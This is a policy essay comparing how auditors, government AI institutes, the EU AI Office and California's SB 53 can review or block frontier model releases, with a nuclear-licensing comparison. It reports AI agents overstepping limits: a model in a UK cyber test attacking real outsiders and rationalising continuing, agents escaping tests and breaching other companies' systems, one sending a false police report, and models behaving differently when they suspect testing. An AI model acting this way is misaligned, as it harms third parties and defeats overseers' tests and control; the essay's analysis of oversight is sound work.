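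There may also be too few qualified people. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff, and sending six people to each of the six companies would take 36. Accounting and consulting firms could supply more auditors, but many of them would have to learn how AI tests go wrong, for instance when a model detects that it is being tested.

Because the Accord is voluntary, an auditor's bad report would not by itself stop a launch. A company that ignored the report might lose customers or investors, as it might after a critical review by METR. An auditor's opinion would have more effect only if a government or another body with power over the company made a decision depend on it.

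## Government AI institutes as reviewers, advisers or deciders

Neither Britain nor the United States has given its institute for testing frontier models the power to stop a model's launch, though a government could give a public body that power.

### Three roles

A public body can take part in a decision about a model in three ways:

| Role | What it does | Powers that mark the role | Effect of an objection |
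|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Reports findings about a model or safety case | Examine evidence, run tests, report the results | The developer, and perhaps the public, know more |
| Adviser | Recommends a decision to someone else | Put the recommendation before the decision-maker | Someone else must decide whether to follow it |
| Decider | Permits, restricts or forbids | Withhold permission, attach conditions, enforce both | The developer may not go ahead |

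Suppose an institute finds that a model helps beginners break into hospital networks. If the institute is a reviewer, it would tell the developer and might publish the finding. If it is an adviser, it would urge a minister to seek a delay to the model's release, and if it is a decider, it would order the delay itself.

The same body can have different roles for different parties. The UK institute, for example, reviews models for their developers and advises ministers. A developer that has always followed an institute's recommendations is still the decider, because it remains free to ignore them.

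### The British, American and European bodies

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of a government department, with no statutory powers over developers | Part of the Department of Commerce, with a voluntary testing programme | The AI Act |
| Access to models | By agreement, often before release | By agreement, often before release | By legal right |
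| Publication | Many test results and methods | Some evaluations, including of Chinese models | Mainly guidance and a code of practice |
| Effect on release | None directly | None directly | Can restrict a model on the EU market |
| Role | Reviewer and adviser | Reviewer and adviser | Decider |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is still part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its access still depends on the developers. Tech Monitor reported that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wanted a bill to make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and to turn the institute into an arm's-length body. In July 2025, a member of Parliament asked whether the government would give AISI statutory powers. The minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*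 (2025).

That access used to be broader. In September 2025, Anthropic said that it had given government researchers its models at several stages of development, along with early safeguards and internal security information. Their findings led Anthropic to change its defences. A year later, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI's pre-release testing, according to Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that this was the first time the company had left AISI out.

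Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share three more models with the UK until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told *Politico* that this was the policy for "every new frontier model" (quoted in Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The policy may explain a delay, but AISI had tested Mythos 5 even though only selected American organisations could use it. Some in Britain feared that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*).

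By October, AISI had published results for Mythos 5.1 and for Claude Opus 5.5, one of the three models. But both were already in use, so AISI had lost the chance to find flaws before launch.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also relies on developers to volunteer. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, too little to assess models systematically.

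Other American officials can still block a model without waiting for CAISI's findings or giving reasons. On June 12, 2026, the government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. According to Sexton, the directive was not based on a systematic evaluation. Another company had found a jailbreak and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety tests. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed.

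### The UK institute's work on safety cases

AISI cannot demand a safety case, but its researchers have helped work out what a good one would contain. They and outside colleagues have written sketches of safety cases that set out an argument step by step and mark the steps that nobody can yet support.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model cannot give cyberattackers significant help. The developer lists the ways an attacker might use the model, picks test tasks that stand in for each, and shows that the model fails them. The developer cannot use this argument if the model passes the tests.

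*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) allows for a capable and hostile model. It describes a hypothetical AI agent that works inside a company and might try to leak sensitive data. A red team plays the hostile agent, and the developer measures how often the safeguards stop it. The developer must then argue that the red team attacked at least as well as the real agent could, and that the safeguards will work as well in real use as they did in the test.

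These sketches give reviewers claims to challenge, but do not bind developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control of models should depend on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation, as well as tests before launch. An outside body responsible for repeated authorisation would need the power to refuse it.

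### How the nuclear regulator decides

In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has that power over reactors. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may build or run a nuclear power station without a site licence, and breaking a licence condition is a crime. One of the standard licence's 36 conditions requires the operator to produce safety cases for every stage from design to decommissioning. Others set hold points, steps the operator may not take without ONR's permission, such as restarting a reactor after its periodic shutdown.

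The operator writes the safety case and has it checked by people in the company who did not write it. A nuclear safety committee, with some members from outside the company, advises on the most important cases. The operator then submits the case to ONR and asks for permission.

Inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) examine the claims that matter most for safety rather than checking every page. They judge these claims against ONR's published principles and the operator's legal duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Specialists in fields such as structural engineering and human error question the operator, and ONR can commission its own analysis. If the inspectors are satisfied, ONR issues a formal permission, sometimes with limits. Otherwise the operator must improve the safety case or give up the plan. ONR publishes reports explaining its main decisions.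 The operator remains legally responsible for safety.

In March 2018, EDF shut down Reactor 3 at Hunterston B in Scotland for an inspection and found more cracks in its graphite core than it had expected. To restart the reactor, EDF had to show that the control rods could still enter the cracked core during a severe earthquake. The reactor stayed off for more than two years. In August 2020, ONR let EDF run it for about six more months, after which EDF would need permission again.

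The reactor stayed off while ONR was undecided, but in Britain and the United States a developer can normally launch a frontier model while AISI or CAISI is still testing it.

### The Mythos 5 test

In July 2026, AISI ran a routine test of how well AI models can attack a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on August 4, covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of these runs, a model took unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The most serious attempts failed, partly because people outside the test were careful, and AISI found no real-world harm.

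The test's design was partly to blame. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, which was standard practice at the time. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test live, and it had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also ruled out the intended solution. But Mythos 5 acted this way even in some runs with correct instructions, so the mistake cannot fully explain its behavior.

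AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem. It then investigated its own test and the model's behaviour, while Anthropic did a separate analysis. AISI and Anthropic published their findings about the model on October 23.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026), found that Mythos 5 often went ahead with actions that, when asked directly, it said would harm real people. A developer therefore cannot rely on a model's good answers about ethics as evidence of how it will behave during a long task. The team also found that the model often gave bad reasons for believing its targets were part of the exercise, and that these reasons always favoured continuing.

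Both organisations then tested newer models in simulations. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) compares the explanations:

| | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Method | 100 invented scenarios | Replays of the original run |
| What it counted | Runs that reached the last stage of an attack on outsiders | Runs in which the model began such an attack |
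| Mythos 5 | 60% | 83% |
| Newer Anthropic models | 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, 0% for Opus 5.5 | 0–13% for these two and an internal research model |
| Why they did better | Better alignment or awareness of the test, and the evidence cannot separate them | Better alignment training may have helped |

Mythos 5 wrote in only 2 per cent of AISI's runs that it might be in an alignment test. Newer Anthropic models wrote this much more often.

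By a rough calculation, awareness of being tested would have to be almost universal to explain Mythos 5.1's result. Suppose the model never misbehaved when it suspected a test, but otherwise did so in 60 per cent of runs, as Mythos 5 did. To reach 0.3 per cent overall, it would have had to suspect a test in 99.5 per cent of runs (0.3 ÷ 60 = 0.005, so 0.5 per cent of runs would be without suspicion). That is possible, because a model may have suspicions it does not write down. The highest figure among Anthropic's newer models is easier to explain this way, because a fall from 83 to 13 per cent would need suspicion in about 84 per cent of replays.

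The size of the improvement is also uncertain. An earlier Anthropic assessment, reported by Ticong, found severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1 and roughly 80 per cent with Mythos 5. A reader who saw only AISI's figure of 0.3 per cent might think Anthropic had nearly solved the problem.

AISI's doubts therefore seem justified, although its figures are also consistent with a real improvement in training. Disguising the tests as ordinary work would help here too, because Anthropic's explanation would be much stronger if newer models still rarely misbehaved.

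### What neutrality requires here

Prakken's adjudicator is neutral because it has no position to defend. AISI was not neutral in this sense, because blaming Mythos 5 for the incident would shift blame away from its own test. Anthropic had the opposite interest in explaining the incident, and it also had a commercial reason to credit its training for the newer models' behaviour.

AISI published its mistakes promptly, which is good evidence of honesty. But people who overlooked a flaw in their own test may overlook it again when they investigate. Anthropic's analysis is only a partial check, because both teams studied the same transcripts and discussed their findings before publication. Still, the teams ran different experiments, and AISI did not adopt the explanation most favorable to Anthropic.

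Neutrality does not require AISI to stay out of the investigation, since it has the records and knows the test. But different people should answer different questions:

- **What did the model do?** AISI can answer this, as long as Anthropic and an outsider can check the transcripts.
- **Was the test safe enough to run?** Somebody who neither designed nor approved it should judge, with access to AISI's internal records.
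- **Why did newer models behave better?** The investigator needs details of Anthropic's training, which AISI says it lacks, and should not work for Anthropic.

AISI is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review. METR did not run the test, but AISI chose METR and discussed the scope of the review with it, and METR also has a team inside Anthropic. A permanent investigator would be better placed to review the test independently. In British aviation, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates crashes separately from the Civil Aviation Authority, because the regulator's own decisions may have contributed to a crash.

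This separation would matter even more if AISI could forbid releases. Anthropic can answer a biased report with its own, as it could in October. But with that power, AISI could ban a model for behaviour that its own test had helped to cause, and Anthropic would need a way to appeal to someone else.

### Should an institute be able to forbid a release?

The best argument for giving a public body the power to decide is democratic. Company executives now accept risks on behalf of people who have no say, whereas a body created by law answers to elected politicians. However, its mandate comes only from its own country's voters. A farmer in Malawi could be harmed by a dangerous model that the American government allowed, but cannot vote that government out.

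Politicians can also abuse the power. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities to Fable 5, but Sexton doubts that the administration would have treated it the same way after a similar warning. A statute could reduce this danger by requiring published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal. A president who appoints the head of the institute could still pressure it, but would find it harder to hide an arbitrary decision.

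AISI has the technical skill to find problems that developers have missed, but deciding whether to release a model also requires weighing its benefits against its risks. Skilled testers can also make bad judgements. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of giving models internet access and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as the models improved. AI regulators also lack assessment principles as settled as ONR's. A new regulator could start by rejecting cases that leave out basic information, such as which version of the model the developer tested, and add stricter standards as the science improves.

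Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is a risk whether an institute reviews, advises or decides. Reviewers depend on developers for access, while a decider attracts more lobbying because its decisions are worth more money. Industry funding is less of a problem if companies cannot choose their regulator. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) recovers most of its costs from nuclear operators, but they cannot replace it with a more lenient regulator.

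Developers might also share less with a body that could ban their products. A company that now shows AISI an unfinished safeguard might in future hand over only what the law required. This is a real drawback, but remaining a reviewer does not guarantee access either. AISI lost early access to several models in September, though it had gained no new powers.

A British licensing law would not necessarily restore that access. Mythos 5.1 was available only to selected American organisations, so Anthropic could have launched it without a licence to sell it in Britain. The United States could impose conditions on American developers wherever they sell, so its choice of who decides matters more than Britain's.

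The last worry is that review would take too long. Sexton notes that developers release frontier models every few months, while agencies like the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. Nuclear operators partly avoid this problem by sorting changes to a plant by their importance for safety. Minor changes need only the company's own checks, while the most significant may need ONR's agreement. An AI regulator could similarly require a full safety case for a much more capable model and a short update for a small change. Developers would have a reason to call every change small, so the regulator should be able to overrule them.

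### Proposals for mandatory vetting

Sexton proposes that every frontier developer should have to pass an independent review before releasing a model in the United States. Either CAISI or licensed private auditors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), could conduct the review. A model that failed could not be released to the public. Any decision to block or release a model would have a time limit and be as reversible as possible. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get new models first.

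CAISI could use classified information more easily, but the White House might interfere with its decisions. IVOs would be further from political pressure, but they could end up approving whatever developers submit, because the developers would pay them. A government could reduce that risk by collecting the fees itself and assigning an IVO to each developer. Under either plan, Sexton wants CAISI to have at least $100 million a year, nearly seven times its present budget.

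Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have included IVOs in proposed legislation. They released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026 and introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would act as a reviewer and would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would then decide whether to suspend or restrict the model, even if it was still in development.

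Sexton objects that neither the FRONTIER Act nor the June draft requires anyone to decide whether to block a model before its public release. A nuclear law written this way would let operators start a reactor without permission, though the regulator could shut down a dangerous one. The AI proposals would not slow developers, but they would rely on the government to notice danger in time. If the current Congress does not pass the Act before its term ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

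In September, the British government declined to support the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would ban the development of superintelligent AI, but it was still "exploring" narrower action on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Such action could include a separate regulator that uses AISI's tests but makes its own decisions. AISI could then keep working informally with developers, and the regulator could reject a safety case even if AISI had found nothing wrong. The regulator would need enough of its own experts to question AISI's findings, or AISI would in practice make the decisions.

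## Legal channels for challenge in the European Union and California

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) of 2025 both require frontier developers to document how they manage severe risks, and both give some people outside the company a formal way to object. The European Commission decides how to handle objections under the AI Act, while only California's Attorney General can seek penalties from a developer that breaks SB 53's safety and transparency rules. Neither the Commission nor the Attorney General has to rule on most of the objections they receive.

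### What the AI Act requires

Article 53 of the EU AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. The developer must keep technical documentation and tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The developer must test such a model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

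National authorities enforce much of the Act, but only the Commission enforces the rules for models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Commission does this through its AI Office. In 2026, the EU amended the Act and postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027. It did not postpone enforcement of the model rules, which began on August 2, 2026.

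Developers can show that they meet Article 55 by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must show in another way that they comply. Signatories write a Safety and Security Model Report for each model with systemic risk. This report is closer to a safety case than any other document required in Europe or California. It describes the model, the risks the developer looked for, the test results and the safeguards. It must also justify the launch by explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable, how large the safety margin is, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate the justification.

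The developer gives the AI Office this report by the time the model goes on the EU market, and updates it at least every six months for its most capable models. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release. The public gets at most a summary, which the developer has to publish only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Outside critics will therefore usually have to work from a summary, since only the developer and the AI Office have read the full case.

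### Contesting a model's classification

Developers have the clearest right to a decision. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has passed, or will pass, the 10²⁵ threshold. It can argue at the same time that the model is an exception. For example, it might say that most of the computation went into learning rare languages and that the model is no better at biology than much older ones. The developer bears the burden of persuasion, and if the Commission rejects the argument as insufficient, the model counts as having systemic risk.

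The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. After six months, its developer may ask for a reassessment, but must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission has to consider the request but can decline to reassess. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

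Members of the public have no matching right to argue that the Commission wrongly exempted a model. The nearest equivalent is the scientific panel's power to tell the AI Office that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk.

### Complaints, alerts and whistleblowers

The right to complain about a model belongs to downstream providers, companies that build their own AI systems on somebody else's model. Under Article 89, their complaint must set out the facts, the provisions concerned and why they think the developer broke them. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) also requires complainants to identify themselves and explain why they qualify. Complainants receive a reference number, and the AI Office promises to tell them if their complaint is ineligible or outside its remit, but it makes no such promise about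 complaints it accepts.

Any other person or organisation can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but it covers only AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision, such as a chatbot whose provider also developed the underlying model. The Commission instructs people not to use it for breaches of Articles 53 to 55. A citizen can therefore use it to complain that a chatbot pretends to be human, but not that its developer assessed the model's risks badly.

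The scientific panel has 60 independent experts. Under Article 90 it may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must name a contact at the developer and describe the facts and the panel's reasons. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) gives the voting rule as a simple majority of all members, so 31 experts must agree if the panel is full. The Commission "may" then use its powers to investigate, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, but an alert does not oblige it to act.

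The European Commission opened a separate channel for people inside the industry in November 2025. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can all use it. They can stay anonymous, and the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* has a secure inbox where they can follow their report's progress and answer questions. Since August 2, 2026, EU whistleblower law has also protected people who report breaches of the Act from retaliation.

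### What the Commission can do to a developer

The Commission can investigate without waiting for a complaint. Article 91 lets it demand documents and other information. If this information is not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, sets out the detailed procedure. Evaluators may receive access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to everything the developer's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators are testing. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal right to either. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must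 consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to the Commission's choice of expert.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with the rules or reduce a risk, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a breach, even before opening formal proceedings. Article 101 allows fines for breaking the rules, ignoring a measure under Article 93, refusing access or supplying misleading information. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

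A case can also end by agreement. If a developer of a model with systemic risk offers during talks to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. It can reopen proceedings if the developer breaks the promise.

Developers have strong procedural rights. Under Article 94, the Commission must give them reasons for any measure and normally allow them at least ten working days to respond before taking it. Before a fine, they receive the preliminary findings and have at least 21 days to submit evidence and up to 50 pages of observations. They can see the documents behind the findings, and their outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the unredacted versions. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

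The complainant has far fewer rights. If the Commission opened proceedings because of a downstream provider's complaint, it must hear that provider's views before closing the proceedings without a fine or other decision under Article 101. The provider has no such right to be heard if the Commission never opens proceedings. The complainant also has no right to read the file, and the procedural rules give it no say in what a developer promises in a settlement.

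### Enforcement in Europe since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports that there were more than 30 recipients and that some requests concerned safety and others copyright.

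In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their AI agents left test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the questions.

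Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that in early December the Commission was preparing cases against both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said that it had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Such requests are the mildest of the Commission's powers, all of which it had held for four months.

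A dispute over the Act's scope could stop these cases. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the incidents happened during tests. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but neither company had meant to test its agents on third parties' computers. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission loses this argument, a developer's most dangerous experiments could fall outside the Act until the model is on the market.

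### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, reproduced as enacted in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying property worth more than $1 billion, in a single incident.

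A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces such risks, and must follow it. The framework must also cover the use of outside evaluators and the risks of using models inside the company. When the developer launches a model, it publishes a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and their results. The developer may redact trade secrets and material whose disclosure would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

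The transparency report must also give people a way to contact the developer. Nothing obliges the developer to write back.

SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also bans large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The AI Act's rules for AI models have no direct counterpart to this ban. Under those rules, the Commission can fine a developer for giving it misleading information, but not simply for misleading the public.

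### Reports to the Office of Emergency Services

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts somebody in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office. The Office must review developers' reports and may review the public's, but the law does not require it to reply to either.

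The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers catastrophic harm, and death or injury caused by loss of control or by the theft or alteration of model weights. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. No injuries have been reported from the attack on Hugging Face, so it would probably count only if OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI in this way.

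Large developers also send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries, the incident reports and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting January 1, 2027, the state must publish anonymised yearly figures on incidents and whistleblower reports. Until then, outsiders have no official count of how often anyone has used these channels.

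### Whistleblowers in California

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person in the company about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not list journalists among the protected recipients. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which also protects reports of legal violations. Contractors have clearer access to the EU's tool than to SB 53's protection.

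Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel and send each person who uses it a monthly update on the investigation and any action the company has taken on the report. These updates are the only continuing response to a challenger that SB 53 requires, and they come from the company whose conduct is in question.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. They must show by a preponderance of the evidence that their report contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then show, by the higher "clear and convincing" standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons even without the report.

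### Enforcement by the Attorney General

Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, which apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. A violation could be a missing report, a misleading statement, an unreported incident or a failure to follow the developer's own framework. For a company with annual sales of $20 billion, the AI Act's maximum fine would be $600 million, equal to the maximum penalties for 600 violations of SB 53.

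On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It alleges that OpenAI did not follow its internal policies, missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. According to the complaint, OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

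The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public bodies act against a public nuisance. The page does not cite SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still help to prove an "unlawful" practice, because the Unfair Competition Law lets plaintiffs base claims on violations of other statutes.

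The older laws cited on the title page allow a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, whereas SB 53 provides only a financial penalty for a breach of its safety and transparency rules. The older laws also apply whether or not an incident fits SB 53's narrow definition. But they require the state to prove more than a paperwork violation. It must persuade the court that OpenAI's statements were deceptive, or that its testing was unfair, unlawful or a nuisance.

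Private groups are trying the same route. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, ask a San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their examples include an AI agent that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

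Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test if it spent resources responding to a practice that threatened its existing mission. If the court accepts that the four groups qualify on this basis, campaigners will be able to seek a ruling from a judge, which SB 53 itself does not allow them to do.

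### The channels side by side

| Channel | Who may use it | What triggers it | Who decides | Possible result | Does the challenger get an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: contesting classification (Art. 52) | The model's developer | Passing 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Commission | Fewer duties | Yes on a claimed exception; the Commission may decline to reassess a designation |
| EU: complaint about a model (Art. 89) | Downstream providers | Suspected breach of the model rules | Commission | Investigation, then an order or fine | Guaranteed only if ineligible or out of remit; a say before resulting proceedings close |
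| EU: complaint about an AI system (Art. 85) | Anyone | Suspected breach by a system the AI Office supervises | AI Office | Investigation or referral | Guaranteed only if out of remit |
| EU: qualified alert (Art. 90) | Scientific panel, by majority | Suspected EU-level risk, or a model that meets the conditions for systemic risk | Commission | Investigation or designation | The Commission need not act; it tells the AI Board, made up of member states, about any measures |
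| EU: Whistleblower Tool | People professionally connected to a provider | Suspected breach | AI Office | Investigation | Progress updates |
| EU: investigation and sanctions (Arts. 91–94, 101) | Commission | Doubts about compliance or risk | Commission; the Court of Justice can review fines | Restriction, withdrawal, binding promises or fine | The developer gets reasons and a hearing |
| California: incident report | Developers must, the public may | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Review, or referral to other authorities | None required |
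| California: whistleblower report | Staff who handle safety risks | Serious danger or breach of SB 53 | The company or the Attorney General | Internal inquiry or lawsuit | Monthly updates from the company only |
| California: SB 53 penalty lawsuit | Attorney General | Breach by a large developer | Court | Up to $1 million per violation | A ruling, unless the case settles |
| California: Unfair Competition Law | Attorney General, some other public prosecutors, and anyone who lost money or property | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice | Court | Injunction or repayment; penalties in public cases | A ruling, if the plaintiff qualifies and the case does not settle |

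### One objection from four people

Suppose a large developer claims in a published summary that its filters stop 99 per cent of dangerous biology requests. That figure comes from a test of an older, stricter set of filters. The filters on the released model stop only 90 per cent, so 100 of every 1,000 dangerous requests get through, rather than the ten readers would expect. Four people find out and object that the claim is misleading.

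An employee who ran the tests can send the logs to the AI Office anonymously in the EU and follow the progress of her report. She will need to connect the summary to a duty in the AI Act, perhaps by showing that the developer assessed the model's risk with the wrong filters or put the same figure in its Model Report. This is easier in California, because SB 53 bans the misleading statement itself. SB 53 also protects her if she goes to the Attorney General, because her job is to assess these risks.

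In both the European Union and California, the authority can read her evidence and do nothing, and she cannot take the challenge further. If the company fires her, she can sue in California, but the judge would rule on why she lost her job and would not necessarily have to decide whether the summary was misleading.

The second objector runs a company that sells a study assistant built on the model. As a downstream provider, he can complain to the Commission. He also has a good legal argument if the developer's documentation repeats the figure, because Article 53 requires the developer to give companies like his a good understanding of the model's limitations. If the Commission opens proceedings as a result, it must hear him before closing them without a decision. If it opens none, he may never learn why. A hospital that only uses the developer's chatbot could not complain this way, although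 it might depend on the filters just as much.

In California, a user cannot sue under SB 53, but may be able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law if they paid for the model because they believed the developer's safety claim. A judge might then have to decide whether the claim was misleading. A contract that sends disputes to private arbitration could still stop the user, as could the cost of paying their own lawyer.

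The third is an academic who has measured the filters' failure rate and can show exactly how. Her evidence may be better than the businessman's, but the EU's general complaints tool excludes the rules she would rely on. She could try to interest the scientific panel, but at least 31 members would have to agree that the model poses a concrete risk to the EU, which is much harder to show than an error in a summary. In California, a misleading figure is not a critical safety incident, so the Office of Emergency Services is the wrong place to report it. She can write to the Attorney General, who need not reply, and she probably has no financial loss to sue over.

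The last is a citizen who read about her research in a newspaper. In Europe he can get no further than the same complaints form. He could complain to the European Ombudsman if he thinks the Commission has handled the matter badly, but the Ombudsman cannot order it to investigate a developer. In California he can use the contact details in the transparency report, though he may not get a reply. If he subscribes to the model, he has at least spent some money, but he would have to show that the claim about biology filters led him to subscribe, which is true of very few subscribers.

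Both systems therefore sort challengers largely by their relationship to the developer. Nuclear licensing in the United States also excludes people who live too far away, but it then applies a contention test to the objection itself. The academic's objection would do well on a test like that, but she has no right to have it assessed that way in Europe or California.

### Criticism and defence

The main criticism of these channels is that few outsiders can force a decision on the merits. The authorities that control access also have reasons to hesitate. The Attorney General is an elected politician in the state where most frontier developers are based, and the Commission has to consider relations with the United States as well as the safety of a model. Either could give a good objection low priority without being corrupt. Because neither has to give reasons, the challenger cannot tell whether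 the authority found the objection wrong, judged it unimportant or did not read it.

This matters more if the authorities have little independent evidence. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which several civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. Academics who test released models could do some of that checking for free, but the Commission has given them no formal way to submit their results as a complaint.

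Defenders of the present rules have good arguments. Giving each of the EU's roughly 450 million people a right to a ruling could overwhelm the AI Office with weak or copied complaints. A full hearing might expose details of a model's safeguards that would help criminals defeat them. Technical staff are also scarce, and hopeless complaints would take time they could spend evaluating dangerous models. Companies could also use complaints to keep a rival's lawyers busy.

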